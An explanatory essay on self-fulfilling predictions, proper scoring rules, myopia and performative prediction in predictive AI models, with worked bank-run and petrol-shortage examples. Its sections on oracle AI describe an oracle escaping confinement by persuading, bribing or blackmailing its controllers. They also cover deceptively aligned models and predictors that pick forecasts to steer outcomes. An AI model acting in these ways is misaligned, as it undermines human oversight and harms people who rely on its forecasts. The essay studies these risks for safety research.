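# Myopic prediction, self-fulfilling prophecies and the conditioning of predictive models

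## Why a system that only predicts can still be unsafe

A predictor is a system whose only output is a forecast, meaning a probability distribution over what someone will observe. Examples include weather models and language models that have only been pretrained, which assign a probability to every possible next token in a text. A predictor doesn't move money or send messages, but it can still change the world because people act on its forecasts, and their actions may alter the event being forecast.

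A self-fulfilling prediction comes true at least partly because someone announced it. If a trusted source forecasts that petrol stations will run dry by Sunday, enough drivers may fill up on Friday to empty them. A self-refuting prediction makes itself less likely, as when a flood warning leads people to put out sandbags in time. Many predictions have neither effect, such as a captain's warning about an iceberg, which can't respond to it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, argues that the predictor's problem arises when others can respond to a warning. Investors can, so a forecaster with influence on a market has to account for predictions that defeat themselves as well as predictions that come true because investors believe them.

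A good track record does not show whether a system's predictions caused the outcomes they described. King and Mertens (2023), writing about automated prediction, observe that it is hard to fault a true prediction and harder to fault a series of them, because a history of accuracy seems to recommend the predictor. A source whose predictions of petrol shortages caused the panic buying that emptied the stations would have an excellent record.

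### The oracle idea

AI safety researchers came to this subject while looking for a form of advanced AI that would be useful without being free to act. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined one candidate, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, which they called Oracle AI. They worried that a system much more capable than people would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, that those goals might be flawed, and that nobody had found a general way to get them right.

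A question-answering machine, or oracle, is appealing because a person can review each answer before acting on it and ignore any that look odd. When an agent runs code or places orders, its mistakes take effect directly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an AI limited to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one, though still potentially dangerous.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains how an AI could still be dangerous even if it were perfectly confined and could affect the world only through its answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle might talk its controllers into giving it more control, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose distant effects lead to its release. The paper reduces this to a small decision problem. A human asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least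 one leads to the oracle's escape, which carries the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore always pick an output that leads to escape.

The result follows directly from assumptions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call deliberately pessimistic. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and assume that some answer would let it escape. As evidence that people can fall for such an answer, they mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle player got out surprisingly often. Those games used a human in place of an AI and had almost no controls. The model does establish a narrower and more useful point, that confinement limits the channel through which a system acts but doesn't change what the system gains by acting through it. Whether a predictor has anything to gain depends on how its developers score it.

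### How developers train and score a predictor

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so as to lower a loss, which is a measure of how bad its outputs are. For a yes-or-no event the simplest choice is the Brier loss, (outcome − p)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an event whose true probability is 0.7:

- a forecast of 0.7 costs on average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 each cost 0.25 and 1.0 costs 0.30.

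If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p = q, so exaggerating or hedging increases the average loss.

A scoring rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: it rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probability, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the general recipe for a forecast o of some number F, such as a share price in three months' time. Pick any smooth, strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upward everywhere) and pay the forecaster

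S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

If F has mean m, the expected payment is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g curves upward, its graph lies above each tangent line except where they touch. The expected payment is therefore at most g(m), and it equals g(m) only when o = m. So honestly reporting the mean maximizes the expected payment for any upward-curving g.

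With g(o) = o², the recipe gives F² − (F − o)², which is the familiar squared error, turned into a reward, plus an extra F². The extra term makes no difference to the forecaster's incentives if the forecaster has no influence over F, but it does if announcing a number helps to bring it about. A forecaster who announces 10 and thereby causes 10 scores 100 under this rule, while one who announces 1 and causes 1 scores 1. Under plain squared error, both score zero, the maximum. So the two rules are interchangeable for forecasting rain but create different incentives for forecasting a share price, which the forecast can affect.

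Language models learn by a similar method. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of their training, they predict the later tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) from the earlier ones. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a very large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Cross-entropy is also proper, so a model minimizes its average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. The proviso that predictions must not affect outcomes also holds at first, since no guess by the model can change the next word of a news article written years ago. It is no longer guaranteed to hold once people read the model's forecasts and respond to them.

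The loss does not determine what happens inside the trained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) lists several things that a language model with low loss might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent minimising its cross-entropy loss and an agent maximising long-run predictive accuracy. The last two differ because an agent maximising long-run accuracy would accept a bad prediction today if it led to better ones later. The reason for wanting a myopic model is to exclude such trades.

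### Myopic training and what it was for

In supervised learning, developers show a model questions with their right answers and correct it on each one. In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to more reward, including reward that arrived later. An episode is one self-contained run of a task, after which the situation resets and the reward count restarts.

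Myopic training scores each output only on its immediate result and gives no credit for what the output makes possible later. In reinforcement learning, this means giving all future reward a weight of zero. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) argues that supervised learning comes close to this without anyone arranging it. Suppose a neural network could make tomorrow's question much easier by answering today's slightly worse. Training would penalise whatever part of the network produced the worse answer today. Tomorrow's gain would be shared by every part able to give the easy answer, whether or not it had helped to make the question easy. Demski compares these other parts to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalised for it, while training weakens the part that manipulates.

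He allowed that the same part of a network might by chance do both jobs, but he thought this arrangement was fragile. He described the post as very rough intuition and asked whether anybody could make the argument formal, so the post offers a tentative reason to expect little pressure towards long-range manipulation under one particular kind of training.

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs for oracles, one of which may choose only from a short list of harmless answers. They found that this restriction was not enough for safety. If the oracle's reward extended over many questions, it could give a series of answers that were each safe alone but dangerous in combination. The reward therefore had to cover only one answer at a time.

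Between 2019 and 2021, the more specific fear of deceptive alignment drove interest in myopia. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training only because doing so will let it pursue some other goal later. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) pointed out that this kind of deception sacrifices reward now for reward later, so a system that never makes such sacrifices should not deceive. Their example was a system that imitates a human. If it is myopic, it will not give the human an overly simple plan today to make them easier to imitate tomorrow.

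They tested the hope on a toy problem with one button. Pressing it earns +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press, and an agent that holds back is doing in miniature what a deceptive model does. Xu and Hubinger then found several ways for an agent with no concern for the future to hold back anyway:

- It may expect its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If both press, it ends up with +1 − 10 = −9; if neither does, with 0.
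- It may not know where in the sequence it stands. Change the penalty so that −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being one of those later agents now expects to lose by pressing, purely on its own account.
- Its goal may simply be "do not press the button", which it can pursue as short-sightedly as anyone likes.

Xu and Hubinger thought the last possibility was unlikely to matter in practice, because such goals seem more complicated than the ones training would more naturally produce. The other two depend on fairly sophisticated reasoning about copies of oneself and one's own place in a sequence, so they are unlikely in a simple forecaster but less so in a very capable one. Xu and Hubinger also worried that myopic training may not produce the myopic cognition they wanted, which is reasoning that disregards later reward. They added that nobody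 had yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

### Myopic does not mean consequence-blind

Hubinger and colleagues define a myopic pure predictor as one that chooses each output to be the best prediction possible, and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. They infer that such a predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer in order to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The definition rules out trading one prediction against another, but it still allows the predictor to choose a prediction that comes true because it was made.

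Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if no one publishes a forecast, and a widely trusted predictor can announce only 10% or 95%. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 10%. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%.

| Forecast announced | Chance of failure after the announcement | Average Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
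| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are accurate once they are public, but the one that ruins the bank has the lower loss, since a nearly certain event is easier to forecast than a less certain one. A myopic predictor that accounts for the effect of its announcement will therefore announce 95%. This is consistent with myopia, because the predictor is minimizing its loss on this one question and not accepting a higher loss now to do better later. It is still steering, because it chooses the prediction for its effect on what happens rather than for what the evidence supports.

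A consequence-blind predictor ignores every effect of its own prediction when judging how likely that prediction is. To estimate the chance that a bank will fail, for example, it considers the bank's books and the state of the economy but not the effect of its own announcement, and arrives at 10%. Consequence-blindness is a stronger property than myopia, which means never trading accuracy now for accuracy later. A consequence-blind predictor has no reason to make that trade, but a myopic predictor may still take into account how its output affects the event it is predicting. Arguments that a system is safe because it is myopic often work only if the system is also consequence-blind.

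Consequence-blindness, the stronger property, has the drawback that its predictions describe what would happen if the prediction had no effect, which is sometimes not what the reader needs to know. Suppose a river has a 90% chance of flooding a town if nobody prepares. A consequence-blind predictor announces 90%, the town builds a barrier, and the streets stay dry. The forecast was useful, but it scores badly for accuracy.

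A predictor that ignores the effects of each answer it gives can still produce a self-fulfilling prophecy when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which operators do this. The predictor treats its earlier answers as facts about the world and revises its forecast in response. The answers keep changing until the predictor reaches one that it would still give after that answer is published, so it arrives at a self-fulfilling forecast without any concept of itself.

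### Chronology

- **2012.** Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom publish their analysis of oracle AI.
- **2017.** Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.
- **October and November 2019.** The debate moves to LessWrong, an internet forum. Its page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* dates Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about an imaginary prediction machine, to 15 October. Two days later John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, took up the case of a machine that does not identify itself with anything in its picture of the world. On Maxwell's account that picture may happen to include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions.
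- **2021.** Xu and Hubinger set out the open problems with myopia.
- **January 2023.** Hubinger and colleagues propose to use language models safely by conditioning them, that is, by choosing with care the observations from which the models predict.
- **2025 and 2026.** Yoshua Bengio and colleagues develop Scientist AI, a programme to build a predictor without goals of its own, in which the effects of deploying a prediction are to have no influence on which predictor the training selects.

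## Self-fulfilling predictions as a fixed-point problem

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932 and a false rumour that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, the queues frightened more depositors, and within two days the bank had failed. Merton adds that without the rumour it would have survived for many years.

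Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In a footnote, he called a self-refuting prediction a "suicidal prophecy".

Merton applied the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Many excluded workers could find work only by replacing strikers, which seemed to confirm the belief. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking because strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions admitted them.

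Requiring the belief to be false at the start is awkward, because sometimes there is no earlier fact for it to contradict. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. Biggs instead asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. For a numerical forecast, that means asking how the chance of the event varies with the number announced.

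### Can a public forecast be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem twenty years before Merton. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his 1928 thesis that an economic forecast with enough authority changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. His example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from his enemy Moriarty. If Moriarty expects him to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. If Moriarty expects him to get off earlier, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end, so any prediction of Holmes's choice that reaches Holmes will be wrong.

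The philosopher Karl Popper called the same phenomenon the "Oedipus effect". Philosophers of science later debated whether it marks a basic difference between the social and natural sciences.

Two 1954 papers gave a mathematical reply to Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect because nobody hears it, from a public one, which may change the event. They asked when a public prediction can still come true.

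The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) of a yes-or-no event after a forecaster announces the probability p. If f is flat, the announcement has no effect. If f slopes upward, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and if it slopes downward, less likely. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after the forecaster announces it.

If f is continuous, so that its graph has no jumps, it must have a fixed point. Consider the gap f(p) − p:

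- At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability.
- At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
- A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between, and there f(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same argument as a drawing exercise. Any line drawn across a square from the left side to the right side, without lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal. When a forecast covers several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem states that any continuous function from a solid shape, like a ball or a cube, into itself maps at least one point to itself.

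Simon studied how polls affect voters. Some voters move towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect), and others move towards the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong each effect is. Suppose that a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that the result rises by a fifth of a point for each point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster announces 52%, the candidate will win 52.4%, but if the pollster announces 52.5%, the candidate will win exactly 52.5%.

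### What the theorem leaves open

The pollster can find the 52.5% figure only by knowing how voters will react. If voters reacted twice as strongly, the correct forecast would be 53.3%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this objection to the 1954 results. The forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone being able to identify it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, but a forecaster who can predict perfectly in private may still not know how much people trust forecasts.

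Continuity is also a restrictive assumption. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

A case with no fixed point is easy to construct. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose announced chance of failure is 0.5 or more. A bank fails with probability 0.2 if rescued and 0.95 if not. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and every forecast of 0.5 or above is too high. Only a downward jump in f, like this one at 0.5, can remove the fixed point, because if f jumps upward, the gap f(p) − p must still go from positive to negative somewhere else.

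*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers a way round both difficulties. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 30% of the occasions when it announces 30%, and likewise for every other number. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve a version of calibration, however abruptly people's reactions change with the forecast, if it may choose its announcements partly at random. It doesn't need to know the reaction function in advance, because it can learn from the outcomes of earlier announcements. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The method requires many comparable cases and a public that keeps reacting in the same way, so it suits loan applications better than national elections.

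In the rescue example, the forecaster could announce 0.499 40% of the time and 0.5 the other 60%. The banks would then fail 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50% of the time. Rounded to whole percentages, the forecasts would all be 50%, matching the failure rate. Calibration in this sense is a weak guarantee, because each bank's chance of rescue would still depend on a difference of 0.001 that the forecaster chooses at random.

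### A bank with two correct forecasts

Even when correct forecasts exist, the theorem doesn't determine which one a forecaster will announce. In a variant of the earlier bank example, the forecaster may announce any probability, and the bank fails with probability 0.2 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.95 otherwise. This reaction function has two fixed points, 0.2 and 0.95, and either would be a correct forecast if announced.

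The Brier loss is not neutral between them. When the true probability q was fixed, the average loss was q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the forecaster could affect only the second term. Now q depends on the forecast, so the average loss is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is after the announcement. It is largest when the event has a probability of one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The second term measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability. A forecaster whose announcements affect the outcome can lower its loss by reducing either term.

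| Forecast announced | Chance of failure afterwards | Unpredictability | Error | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.1375 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The forecast of 0.95 has less than a third of the loss of the forecast of 0.2. Out of a hundred such banks, twenty fail after a forecast of 0.2 and ninety-five after a forecast of 0.95, so a predictor that minimises its loss will cause seventy-five more failures. Even a forecast of 0.65, which is 30 percentage points too low, has a lower loss than the forecast of 0.2, which is exactly right.

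Scoring forecasts for accuracy therefore rewards a predictor for making the world more predictable, whether the outcome is good or bad. If announcing a 0.01 probability of failure made the bank almost certain to survive, the same loss would favour that forecast.

Correct forecasts can differ in loss. Suppose people believe a forecaster so completely that the reaction function is simply f(p) = p. Every forecast is then correct, but a forecast of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have zero loss. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have the highest loss of any available forecaster.

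### When the best-scoring forecast is false

In the bank example, the forecast with the lowest loss is true once announced, but in other cases it may not be. Suppose a town's petrol stations have a 20% chance of running dry if the forecast is zero, and each extra percentage point of forecast adds half a point to that chance because more drivers fill up early. Then f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The only fixed point is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster who announces it is right, and has an average loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Putting f into the formula for the loss gives

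L(p) = (0.16 + 0.3p − 0.25p²) + (0.04 − 0.2p + 0.25p²) = 0.20 + 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel, so the loss rises linearly with the forecast and is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster who announces that a shortage is impossible has an average loss of 0.20, although a shortage then happens one time in five. The false forecast scores better than the true one because it calms drivers, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the forecast's error raises it.

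The incentive in this example is general. For any smooth reaction function f, the slope of the Brier loss at a fixed point p is f′(p)(1 − 2p). This slope is zero only if small changes in the forecast have no effect on the event or if the correct forecast is exactly 0.5. Otherwise, a forecaster can lower its loss by moving its forecast slightly away from the fixed point, in whichever direction pushes the event's real probability further from 0.5. The incentive is absent in the bank example only because the reaction function there is flat around both fixed points. These results are for the Brier loss, and other scoring rules create different incentives.

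In this example the false forecast does some good, since it halves the chance of a shortage. But a predictor that minimised its loss would choose the forecast only because it gives the lowest loss. It would choose the same forecast even if drivers ought to fill up, for instance because a storm was about to close the roads.

### Performative stability and performative optimality

Machine-learning researchers study the same structure under the name of performative prediction. The field began with *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper by Perdomo and colleagues. They replace the single forecast p with a model that has adjustable numbers θ, and the reaction function with a "distribution map" D(θ), the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys the model. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D. They then define two ways for a model to be best:

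- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, θ minimises Risk(·, D(θ)), with the data held fixed.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that its own deployment would produce. In symbols, θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), with the data changing along with the model.

If people do not react to the forecast, the same model satisfies both definitions. For a single forecast with the Brier loss, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The bank therefore has two stable forecasts, 0.2 and 0.95, but only 0.95 is optimal. For the petrol stations, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

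Developers often respond to changing data by retraining a model on the newest observations. Suppose they first announce that a petrol shortage has probability 0. They then observe shortages 20% of the time and retrain the model to announce 0.2. Shortages rise to 30%, and with further retraining to 35% and then 37.5%. The forecast's distance from 0.4 halves each time, so retraining settles on the stable forecast rather than the optimal one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general theorem that retraining converges to a unique stable model if people react weakly enough relative to how sharply the loss curves. For a single forecast p scored by the Brier loss, this holds if the slope of f stays below 1 in size, where f(p) is the probability of the event once p is announced. If instead f(p) = 1 − p, retraining from a forecast of 0.2 gives 0.8, then 0.2 again, and never settles.

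In the bank example, the outcome depends on the starting forecast. Retraining from a forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.2, and retraining from 0.6 leads to 0.95. In both cases the final model would pass a check against fresh data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, although a different model might have had a lower loss.

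They also split a model's loss after deployment into two parts, which they call learning and steering. Suppose the current forecast is 0.4, and petrol shortages happen 40% of the time. On those data a forecast of 0 would have a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast, so a forecaster who only learned from existing data would never choose it. But announcing 0 changes the data in a way that lowers its loss by 0.20, to 0.20, so all of its advantage over the current forecast comes from steering. The example doesn't show whether a training process would ever discover that advantage.

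Developers don't have to score a model for accuracy alone. Perdomo points out that the loss can include the outcome itself, for example by adding a penalty for each bank that fails. This penalty would favour the calm forecast, but developers would then be deliberately giving the predictor an incentive to influence what happens. If the loss consisted only of this penalty, the predictor would have no incentive to be truthful.

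### How people react to forecasts

These examples assume reaction functions, and whether real people behave this way is an empirical question. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's experiment at an American elementary school tested the effect of a forecast that had no evidence behind it. All the children took an intelligence test, and the experimenters told teachers that it had identified pupils who would make remarkable gains over the next eight months, but they had picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others.

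Because the children were selected at random, their earlier ability could explain the difference only by chance. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how large such effects usually are, since it comes from one school. Biggs notes that the first findings received wide press coverage, so teachers in later replications may have grown suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of talented pupils. He regards such experiments as giving a lower bound on the effect a sincerely held belief can have.

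A forecast can also look accurate because it changes how people measure the outcome, even if the outcome itself stays the same. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe software that predicts where crime will be high. A police department sends extra patrols there, and the officers record crimes they would otherwise have missed. The recorded crime rate rises even if the amount of crime does not. Similarly, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well may give the same essay a higher mark.

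Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change their choices merely because they believe an AI has predicted them. They ran four preregistered online experiments with 1,305 participants. Most of the experiments used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The participant knows this rule and knows the contents are already fixed, but doesn't know the prediction.

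Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, whatever the prediction was. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants still took only Box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. The gap was wider in the second study, which had 601 participants, with 45.0% taking only Box B in the AI condition and 15.3% in the wheel condition. Talking to a chatbot before choosing made no significant difference, with 42.0% taking only Box B. Across both studies, the odds of taking only Box B were 3.39 times higher with the AI.

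No AI predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, the researchers programmed the supposed predictor to expect every participant to take only Box B. The effect therefore came entirely from what participants believed about it. Naito and Shirado suggest that some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted. With these payments, someone who reasons this way should take Box B alone only if they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The average estimate in the second study was about 62%, and participants who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both, so belief in the AI's accuracy does not by itself explain who gave up the dollar.

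The third study replaced the boxes with three imagined situations, such as a job applicant deciding whether to attend another company's interview. The 303 participants made the choice equivalent to taking one box in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. People seem to defer to predictors in general, though in this study they deferred somewhat less to the AI than to the expert.

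In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take only Box B and that the other 101 would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. The gain came from the second group, in which more and more participants took both boxes. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could have concluded that the AI was getting better at prediction.

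Naito and Shirado rightly call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it need not involve much faith in AI. The prediction came true largely because it controlled the payments, and a participant who keeps finding Box B empty has a good reason to take the sure dollar. Better evidence of deference is that 30.6% of this group still took only Box B in the last round, after the AI had repeatedly predicted the opposite. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% in the random condition of their second study, but those participants had chosen only once, and the fourth study had no random group of its own.

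None of the four studies measured a reaction function directly, because participants never saw a forecast of their own choice before making it. The studies show that the existence of a prediction can change behaviour when the stakes are a few dollars, but not how much more likely people are to do something when a forecaster announces an 80% chance of it rather than 40%.

How far a doctor's prediction of recovery fulfils itself depends partly on how strongly the doctor believes it. Biggs describes a new operation for angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, that at first reduced patients' pain impressively. When surgeons later compared it with a sham operation, they found that it had no physical benefit. Patients in that comparison also reported less relief than the early patients, whose enthusiastic surgeons had believed in the treatment.

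A forecast can also do harm by guiding treatment, even if the patient never hears it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a certain brain injury die under full intensive care, and that a model correctly gives each patient a 60% chance of dying. Its average Brier loss is 0.24. A hospital then decides to withdraw intensive care from any patient whose forecast is above 50%, and 95 of every 100 die. The model's forecast is still 60%, which is now wrong by 35 points, but its loss falls to 0.17 because the deaths have become more predictable. If the developers retrain it on the new records, its forecast will rise to 95% and its loss will fall to 0.0475.

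Every routine accuracy check would show an improvement, even though 35 more patients in every hundred would die. The hospital could not find the mistake in its new records, because they would no longer include anyone with this injury who had received full care. To find it, the hospital would have to keep treating some patients despite their forecasts and count how many survived.

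## When training rewards a predictor for steering

The lowest-loss forecast for the petrol stations was false, but training may never find the forecast with the lowest loss. Training either corrects a model in small steps or picks the best of several models. The result depends on whether the effects of a forecast influence the corrections or the choice.

### Two gradients for one loss

Developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute the direction in which small changes to the model's numbers would raise the loss fastest (the gradient) and move the numbers the opposite way. When a forecast influences the event, changing it alters the average loss in two ways, through the forecast's error and through the probability of the event itself. For the Brier loss, the slope is

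2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) f′(p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from the error, and (1 − 2p) f′(p) comes from the world's reaction. For the petrol stations, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the error term is zero at the fixed point of 0.4 and the reaction term is 0.1. The two terms sum to 0.1 at every forecast, so training on the full slope would lower the forecast from 0.4 to 0, which maximises the score.

A developer could do this by accident, without knowing f. Policy gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, vary the model's outputs at random, score each one after the event, and make the better-scoring outputs more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this would push an oracle towards the score-maximising report. Learning the average score of every possible prediction and then announcing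 the highest-scoring one would have the same effect. Neither method needs a reward that extends beyond a single question, so myopic scoring does not prevent this effect.

Ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, treats the observed outcome y as a fixed number and corrects the forecast towards it. The gradient is then 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)) over many outcomes and leaves out the reaction part. Machine-learning researchers call this a stop-gradient, because the correction does not pass back through the process that produced the outcome. The average correction is zero only where p = f(p), so if the predictor settles, it settles at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it will settle there if it starts close enough and people react weakly enough. For the Brier loss, a slope of f below 1 in absolute value at the fixed point is enough.

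Their example of a bank run shows what stop-gradient training leaves undecided. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under stop-gradient training, a forecast that starts below 60% moves to 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves to 90%. The starting point therefore decides whether the bank will probably survive, though nobody chose it for that reason. The loss doesn't favour either result, since both cost 0.09 on average.

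The score-maximising report in this example is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has an average loss of 0.054. Training on the full slope would reach it from any start above a threshold slightly over 50%. From a lower start, training would stop near 3%, where the real chance of a run is about 8%. That report is not a fixed point. It is also not the best available, because gradient methods find nearby optima and not necessarily the global one.

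The same split appears in the theory of online learning, where a forecaster makes one prediction after another and is judged by regret, the gap between its score and the score of the best rival. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rival on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own announcements. By this measure, a forecaster who keeps announcing 0.4 for the petrol stations has no regret, and one who keeps announcing 0 has a regret of 0.04 per forecast, because a rival announcing 0.2 would have scored better on the same outcomes. Other researchers score the rival on the outcomes its own announcements would have caused. By that measure, announcing 0 has no regret and announcing 0.4 has a regret of 0.04 per forecast. A guarantee that a forecasting algorithm has "no regret" could therefore mean that it ends up accurate or that it ends up steering, depending on which definition of regret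 is used.

### Retraining, and four oracles on one problem

Repeated retraining also leaves out how outcomes react to predictions, since each new model fits outcomes that have already happened. It differs from stop-gradient training mainly in the size of its steps. In the earlier example where f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining never settled, but small gradient steps from 0.2 converge to 0.5. So retraining either reaches a fixed point or never settles, and it does not search for the fixed point with the lowest loss.

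A toy simulation from 2019 makes this concrete. It compares the two oracle designs from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* with two others, all on the same problem. At each step the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces a number y whose average, f(x), depends on x. The oracle's loss is (x − y)², so its average loss is the squared gap between x and f(x) plus the variance of y. Four places on the line matter:

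- At x = −2 there is a fixed point with a loss of 1.
- At x = 4 there is another fixed point, but y varies a great deal there and the loss is 16.
- At x = −2.5 the average outcome is −3, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but y has no randomness and the loss is only 0.25.
- In a tiny region around x = 2.5 the loss is zero. This stands for an answer that gets a perfect score by cheating, for instance by tricking the person who checks it.

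The "deluded" oracle does not represent its own influence. It starts with a random forecast and then always predicts the average of all outcomes so far. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps, 69.3% ended at the fixed point of 4, where the loss is 16. The other 30.7% fell to −5, the lowest forecast the oracle could make, where the loss is 9. Without that limit, the loss would have grown forever. These shares are close to what the set-up implies, because the fixed point at −2 repels nearby forecasts (f has a slope of 2 there) and 30% of the possible starting points lie below it. Learning from experience raised the oracle's loss, which was lower early in the runs than after it had settled.

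The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 steps trying them and the other 9,000 announcing whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an average loss of 1, from noise at −2 and from error at −3, so a near-even split is expected. The oracle picks a report that maximises its score among those allowed, but in about half of the runs that report isn't a fixed point.

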